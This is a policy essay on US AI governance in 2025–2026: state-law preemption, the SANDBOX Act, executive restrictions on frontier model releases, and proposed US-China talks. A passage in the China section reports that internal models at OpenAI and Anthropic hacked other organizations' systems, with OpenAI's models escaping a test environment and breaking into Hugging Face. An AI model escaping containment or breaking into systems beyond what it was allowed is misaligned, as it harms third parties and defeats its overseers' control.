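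The argument supports a common standard, but the 2025 moratorium would have suspended state rules without creating a federal one. Conner is open to preemption, writing that a federal framework "may or may not eventually include" it, but he objects to removing the state laws first. Some supporters of preemption see the politics similarly. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argues that it will take a bipartisan deal even with all three branches of government involved.

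### Colorado, the FTC and Congress in 2026

The Justice Department entered its first case on April 24, 2026, when it asked to join a suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to block Colorado's 2024 law on AI in employment, housing, credit, insurance and other important decisions. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) reports that the department argued that a law against discriminatory results forces developers to "discriminate based on race, sex, religion" to avoid those results, and so violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Conner had expected a commerce clause argument instead. xAI made that argument itself, along with free speech claims, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ joins xAI in lawsuit challenging Colorado AI Act*.

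The court never ruled on any of it. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that within days all the parties, including Colorado's attorney general, asked the judge to suspend the deadlines because legislators might replace the law. On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a new version based on giving people notice. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

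Colorado weakened its law after the federal government sued and before any judge had found fault with it, which appears to fit Conner's prediction. The lawsuit may have hurried the state along, but Colorado might well have rewritten the law without it. Governor Polis, a Democrat, had long criticized the law and, Bullock notes, had even supported federal preemption to get rid of it. In the one early ruling, a federal court sided with California, refusing xAI an injunction against the state's law on the disclosure of training data, and xAI appealed.

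On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2–0 to seek comment on a policy statement that used a different theory, under which a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC answered that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Bullock had foreseen such a statement in the draft order. He expected that it would not displace state laws on its own, but that companies would cite it in court.

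Congress moved away from a broad ban. In March the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a framework that would also shield developers from lawsuits. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) judged that a lack of consensus could doom the framework. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. State lawmakers again feared losing their powers, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026).

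The same two members' FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. On November 19 Trahan proposed preserving more state law through "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. That would meet most of Conner's objection, but it would give developers much less of the uniformity they have asked for, because states could still set different rules above the federal minimum. At the end of November 2026 no preemption statute existed, and Democrats were about to take control of the House.

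### The SANDBOX Act

Cruz had meanwhile turned to federal rules with his SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025. It would let companies ask the White House science office to waive federal regulations that get in the way of an AI product. Hendrix and Lennett (2025) report in *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations* that the agency responsible for the rule would have 90 days to respond, and the science office would treat silence as no objection. Steptoe's *A proposed framework for enforcement discretion could significantly advance deployment of AI* explains that a waiver would last two years and could be renewed for up to ten years in total, and that the program would end after twelve years unless Congress extended it.

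Suppose a bank wants to offer an AI financial adviser without a disclosure that a federal agency requires. The bank could apply for a waiver if the agency created the requirement by regulation, but not if Congress wrote it into a statute. A waiver would not protect the bank from state law or customer lawsuits.

Alvarez and Conner attacked the bill in *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse for Unfettered Deregulation*, a September 2026 CAP report. They object that it creates "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation" under the guise of promoting innovation. They are right about the breadth, since Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, finds that the waivers could reach nearly any agency rule, and the requirement to involve AI would exclude little because so many products now contain some. "Unfettered" is an exaggeration, though,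 because statutes, state laws and private lawsuits would still apply.

Cruz says a sandbox is "not a free pass" and would give entrepreneurs "room to breathe" within guardrails, according to IAPP's *US senator aims to advance US AI leadership*. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz's AI Policy Framework* lists Dell and the Coalition for Health AI among the supporters. Loesel (2025), in *Putting Our AI Regulations to the Test*, likens sandboxes to clinical trials for regulations, in which officials could see what happens without a rule before deciding whether to keep it.

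Nabil (2025), in *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act*, a paper for the National Taxpayers Union, favors regulatory sandboxes but finds that the bill has no mechanism for turning its sandbox's lessons into wider reform. He also thinks the waivers are too broad and too long and that the White House would have too much control over them. Because he does not share CAP's general suspicion of deregulation, his agreement on these points counts for more than another consumer group's would.

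### The evidence of industry influence

Conner ends his December 2025 article by saying that Trump is acting illegally while rewarding "some of his strongest corporate supporters", which is close to Nelson's earlier remark about payback. The public record shows that AI companies and their allies wanted much of what the administration tried to do, but there is less evidence in it of why the administration did it.

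The U.S. Chamber of Commerce openly backed a moratorium on state and local AI rules. Build American AI, the advocacy arm of an AI industry political action committee, openly supports preemption even without new federal consumer protections for AI. Its director, Nathan Leamer, says in TechCrunch's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown* that existing law on fraud and product liability is enough.

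As his most specific evidence of industry influence, Conner says the December order echoes a commerce clause argument that Andreessen Horowitz made in September 2025. The order directs the task force to challenge state laws on the ground that they "unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce". Bullock writes more cautiously that the draft "presumably" refers to the firm's argument, and notes that a number of commentators had made the same one in recent months. The resemblance suggests that officials knew and liked the argument, but it can't show who proposed the wording.

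The AI Action Plan is weaker evidence of industry influence. It incorporated many of the public comments, but the White House had also invited them from people outside industry. Its advice on state rules also fell well short of the moratorium the Chamber supported.

Trump's officials also had their own reasons. In Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), Harmeet Dhillon, an assistant attorney general, objects to laws that make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology". The same complaint led to the "woke AI" order. An administration that only wanted to please the companies would be unlikely to have signed it. The Justice Department sided with Musk's company, xAI, in Colorado, which helped the company whatever the motive. To show that this was a reward, Conner would need evidence such as drafts, correspondence or testimony linking the decision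 to the company's support, and his article offers none.

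## Federal control of model releases in 2026, and what Conner proposes

While the administration was trying to stop states from regulating AI developers, it began to influence when some developers could release their models. This started with Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026.

### From the June order to the August framework

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order relies on agencies' existing powers and deals mainly with cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, whereas Biden's order paid more attention to whether models act in line with human values. De Mooy (2026) explains in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that Trump told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for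 giving the government early access to new models.

The law firm DWT (2026) notes that participation is voluntary for developers. A participating developer gives the government a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government can choose together. The order also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* found "little appetite to regulate the booming AI industry" in the order.

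Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to require Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's account in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone, and they stayed off the market for weeks. An official told Axios that the administration had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

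On June 26, OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI said the government had requested the limit, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. In early August, officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework and declined to publish it.

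### The de facto licensing argument

In his August 2026 article for the Center for American Progress, Conner argues that although none of these steps is a licensing regime by itself, together they amount to one, because the president now decides what standards a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it. Congress has not explicitly authorized this. Conner calls the result de facto licensing because a developer can legally refuse a request but would be reckless to do so after watching Anthropic lose its products for weeks.

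The administration says review is voluntary, and the text of the order supports that. Conner sees a "stark contradiction" between the disclaimer and the June 12 ban, but the disclaimer only limits what that section of the order authorizes. It doesn't stop Commerce from using export controls, a power Congress has delegated to the executive branch. Anthropic also can't have lost its models for staying out of the framework, because the framework did not exist yet.

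Conner's argument is stronger as a description of how companies now have to behave. Anthropic turned down a request to pause and lost both models. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to a similar request, and it launched broadly within two weeks of agreeing. But two cases are thin evidence for a whole system, and outsiders can't check whether later reviews work the same way while the framework is secret.

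Critics of the restrictions also include people who want less regulation than Conner does. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House, discussed with Lawfare why the executive branch lacks clear legal authority to make developers submit models for vetting. He has helped design a voluntary alternative, in which the government would "kick the tires" of new models through NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the restrictions could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. Conner agrees with Ball that the authority is missing, but he wants Congress to grant some of it.

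Conner worries most about what officials could do in secret. They could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. He doesn't claim that either has happened.

By October the framework was still unpublished. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The first question matters because a "frontier" model is one that matches or exceeds the best of its time, so a developer can't tell from the definition alone whether its next model will count. A restriction on sharing would affect allies such as Britain, whose AI Security Institute has tested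 American models before release.

Five Democratic senators had sent a letter on August 3 asking about the administration's standards and legal powers, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Conner concedes that the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done the same. CAP had already argued that the executive branch may need to act against a model that endangers national security. But Conner distrusts how the Trump administration uses this power, partly because it was already fighting Anthropic.

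That fight began in February 2026 over the military's use of Anthropic's AI in classified settings. Axios reports that the Pentagon eventually designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label that can shut a supplier out of defense work, and that Anthropic challenged the designation in court. OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems the day after the government moved against Anthropic. According to the Center for American Progress, Conner argued in a March essay for The UnPopulist that the administration wanted to ignore the safety restrictions on AI to assert American dominance, including in the war on Iran. The essay's title credits Anthropic with doing "Congress' job" of preventing Trump from abusing AI.

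Conner treats the designation as part of a pattern of retaliation that makes the June 12 ban suspect. The timing is consistent with retaliation. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein describes the ban as a "standardless export letter" based on disputed technical facts and personality conflicts. But Mythos did have dangerous abilities, and officials asked for a pause before they imposed anything. The government also held back OpenAI, which was on better terms with the Pentagon.

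If officials had no grudge against Anthropic and acted only because it would not pause, then refusing was enough to get a model banned, which contradicts the administration's claim that review is voluntary. Evidence against retaliation can therefore be evidence of de facto licensing. A published standard would make it easier to tell a safety decision from a punishment, because outsiders could ask whether the model met it.

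### The proposals and who would act on them

Conner's main proposal is for Congress to pass a law setting clear processes and requirements for frontier models. He thinks the law may include a temporary power for the president to restrict a model. Whatever legal authority the president used, any restriction would have to be disclosed and would be subject to court review and possibly a vote by Congress to override it. In the fall of 2026, his colleagues at the Center for American Progress published related proposals on workers, prices and the military.

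| Proposal | Made by | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings on the Mythos and GPT-5.6 restrictions | Conner | Congress, or the next Congress if this one refuses |
| A federal framework for frontier models | Conner | Congress |
| A temporary power to restrict a model, with safeguards | Conner | Congress would grant it, the president would use it and courts would review it |
| Bans on the most harmful uses of AI, and a response to job losses | Conner | Congress |
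| Guardrails on military AI | Allison McManus | Congress, in the annual defense bill |
| Collective bargaining across whole industries during the transition to AI | Aurelia Glass | Lawmakers, unions and employers |
| Limits on using personal data to set individual prices | Megan Shahi, Zoë Baird and Jared Bernstein | The Federal Trade Commission |
| Talks with China on the pace of AI development | Conner, Damian Murphy and Jonathan Fritz | The Trump administration |
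| A joint select committee on automated AI research | CAP | Both houses of Congress |

States could go to court without waiting for Congress. DWT (2025) considered them "certain to challenge" any concrete step to carry out the December 2025 order against state AI laws. A state that had lost a grant would have the most direct grounds to sue, and it could argue, as Conner does, that only Congress can displace state law.

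States could also ban harmful uses of AI. Conner asks Congress for such bans and doesn't list the uses he has in mind, but firing workers by algorithm without a human decision would be an obvious candidate. That ban would regulate employers rather than developers, so developers could still release one model nationwide. The FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan House bill that would limit state rules for AI developers, would still allow states to pass it.

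### The June restriction under Conner's safeguards

Under Conner's system the government might still have restricted Mythos and Fable, but Commerce would have needed to show that the models met a standard already in law, such as an ability to break into critical infrastructure without expert help. It would also have had to disclose the restriction and presumably its reasons, perhaps with some technical details kept classified. In June the public instead learned the directive's contents from Anthropic, and learned of the earlier request from an unnamed official.

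Anthropic could then have asked a judge to examine the disputed facts. This would be a real change, because the main export control statute exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual court review of agency actions, though a company can still bring constitutional claims. Commerce would have had to defend its evidence, though Anthropic might still have lost because judges tend to defer to the executive on national security.

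Under Conner's proposal, the ban would also have had an end date, though he doesn't propose a number of days. With a 14-day limit, for example, it would have lapsed on June 26 unless the government had justified an extension.

The congressional override looks like the weakest of these protections. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't cancel an executive action just by voting against it. Congress must pass a measure and send it to the president, who would probably veto it, so canceling a restriction would normally take two-thirds of both houses. Congress could avoid this problem by making each restriction expire unless lawmakers voted to continue it, but then a dangerous model could return to the market if Congress acted too slowly.

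A larger gap is that a court may have had no formal restriction to review in OpenAI's case, because the company agreed to limit GPT-5.6. Conner wants his safeguards to cover any action to restrict a model, and a law could define that to include private requests. Otherwise, officials could avoid every safeguard by making such requests and relying on companies' fear of being treated as Anthropic was.

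Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants something similar to Conner's plan. In an essay that Rozenshtein quotes, he argues that the government should be able to block a model if a third-party assessment finds unacceptable risks, with protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The outside assessment would usefully add to Conner's list, because it would give a judge some evidence from neither the company nor the administration.

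A critic of Trump might still ask why Congress should give him this power, since his current authority is doubtful and a statute would make it secure. Conner's answer has to be that presidents will restrict models anyway and that a limited power is safer than an improvised one. Events in June 2026 give that answer some support, but it holds only if Congress passes the limits together with the power and stops presidents from using other laws to avoid them.

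### Talks with China

A national law would not slow Chinese developers. In September 2026, before planned U.S.-China talks, Conner, Murphy and Fritz addressed that problem in the Center for American Progress paper *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*. "Pacing the frontier" means moderating the speed of AI development so that methods of controlling models can keep up. The phrase comes from a July statement signed by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies. That month, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked other organizations' systems.

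The three authors did not expect a treaty. They wanted the American side to begin with a technical briefing on OpenAI's incident, in which models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and then to seek five results:

1. an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns;
2. a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI, as distinct from commercial competition;
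3. a working group with a date for its next meeting;
4. a joint declaration that both countries should publish research on aligning and controlling AI;
5. a joint statement by Trump and Xi Jinping on the risk of losing control.

The authors list the main objections to a deal with China: Beijing may not act in good faith, nobody could monitor or enforce the deal, and the United States might fall behind. They reply that the two sides need a common interest rather than trust. An uncontrollable American model could threaten the Chinese Communist Party's hold on power, so Beijing has selfish reasons to talk.

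That is a good argument for a hotline and a working group, which cost little and need hardly any verification. It is a weaker argument for a slowdown, because each government would need to know that the other's laboratories had also slowed. The report leaves that problem to later talks.

The research proposal is also more contentious than it acknowledges. It argues that better control techniques give no country or company a lasting competitive advantage. But a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably usually makes it a better product too, so companies have a reason to keep it to themselves. The proposal does sensibly argue that Americans would be safer if Chinese developers used American safety methods, even if China published nothing in return.

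Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was due to lead the American delegation, had rejected a pause two days before the report came out, saying "We can't pause" because the Chinese wouldn't. Trump also resisted calls to slow down that month, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). On October 1, CAP published a scorecard on Xi's visit to Washington, concluding that the administration had failed to secure meaningful wins on AI. Fritz was an author of both documents, so the scorecard isn't an independent verdict.

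### The joint committee and the bills before Congress

Late in 2026, CAP turned to Congress with *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI*. The paper concerns automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, and it calls the potential threat to the world urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. A joint select committee is a temporary panel with members from both houses, and it could deal with the whole subject, whereas existing committees would each handle a part.

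Such a committee's power depends on the resolution that creates it. In 2011 Congress gave a joint select committee on the deficit a fast track to a floor vote, but its members deadlocked and never produced a bill. An AI committee could fail the same way if its members disagreed about whether to slow development at all.

In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) had suggested in September that Congress instead rebuild the in-house technology office it lost in 1995 under Newt Gingrich. This would help with a weakness in CAP's plan, since members of a new committee would otherwise depend heavily on AI companies to explain automated research. The office would take time to staff and could only advise, but Congress could create both the office and the committee.

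Lawmakers had introduced dozens of AI bills by September, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Conner and CAP's position on automated research falls between two of them. The bipartisan Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have NIST track AI's ability to improve itself, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Developers could decline NIST's evaluations, and the bill would create no new mandates, MeriTalk reports. It would therefore give officials information only about companies that chose to cooperate. Representative Ro Khanna would go further and temporarily ban "recursive" AI, which improves itself, as part of a broader bill covered in Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026).

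Conner names the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address some of the issues he raises. His welcome for the FRONTIER Act is a little awkward, because he and his co-authors cite Illinois' audit law to show China that American companies face outside scrutiny. The bill would bar states from placing new audit duties on developers, which could stop others from following Illinois. Conner has not ruled out preemption as part of a federal framework, so he could accept this if the federal audits were at least as strict.

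Some objections to these plans come from the left. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, ask why Democrats are panicking when they could use existing laws, and suggest that AI companies may favor a slowdown because they are burning through investors' money. The companies' motives are a good reason for Congress to distrust a pacing plan written by the industry, but they have no bearing on whether the danger is real. Existing law may be enough to punish a company whose model hacks someone, but it provides no clear procedure for blocking a dangerous release.

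The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favors faster adoption of AI, objects to slowing AI progress in *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026). In *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026), the center's Daniel Castro sees two possible alliances. Progressive Democrats and populist Republicans could join to constrain the pace of development, or pragmatists in both parties could join to speed up adoption and strengthen American leadership. Conner's proposals would need votes from both groups. The first is more likely to support pacing, while the second might accept a licensing law with firm deadlines and court review if the alternative were unpublished rules.

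Public opinion favors the first group for now. In the five national polls that Hendrix compares, between 55 and 77 percent of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The pollsters worded their questions differently, and none of those figures measures support for a temporary restriction power or a joint committee.
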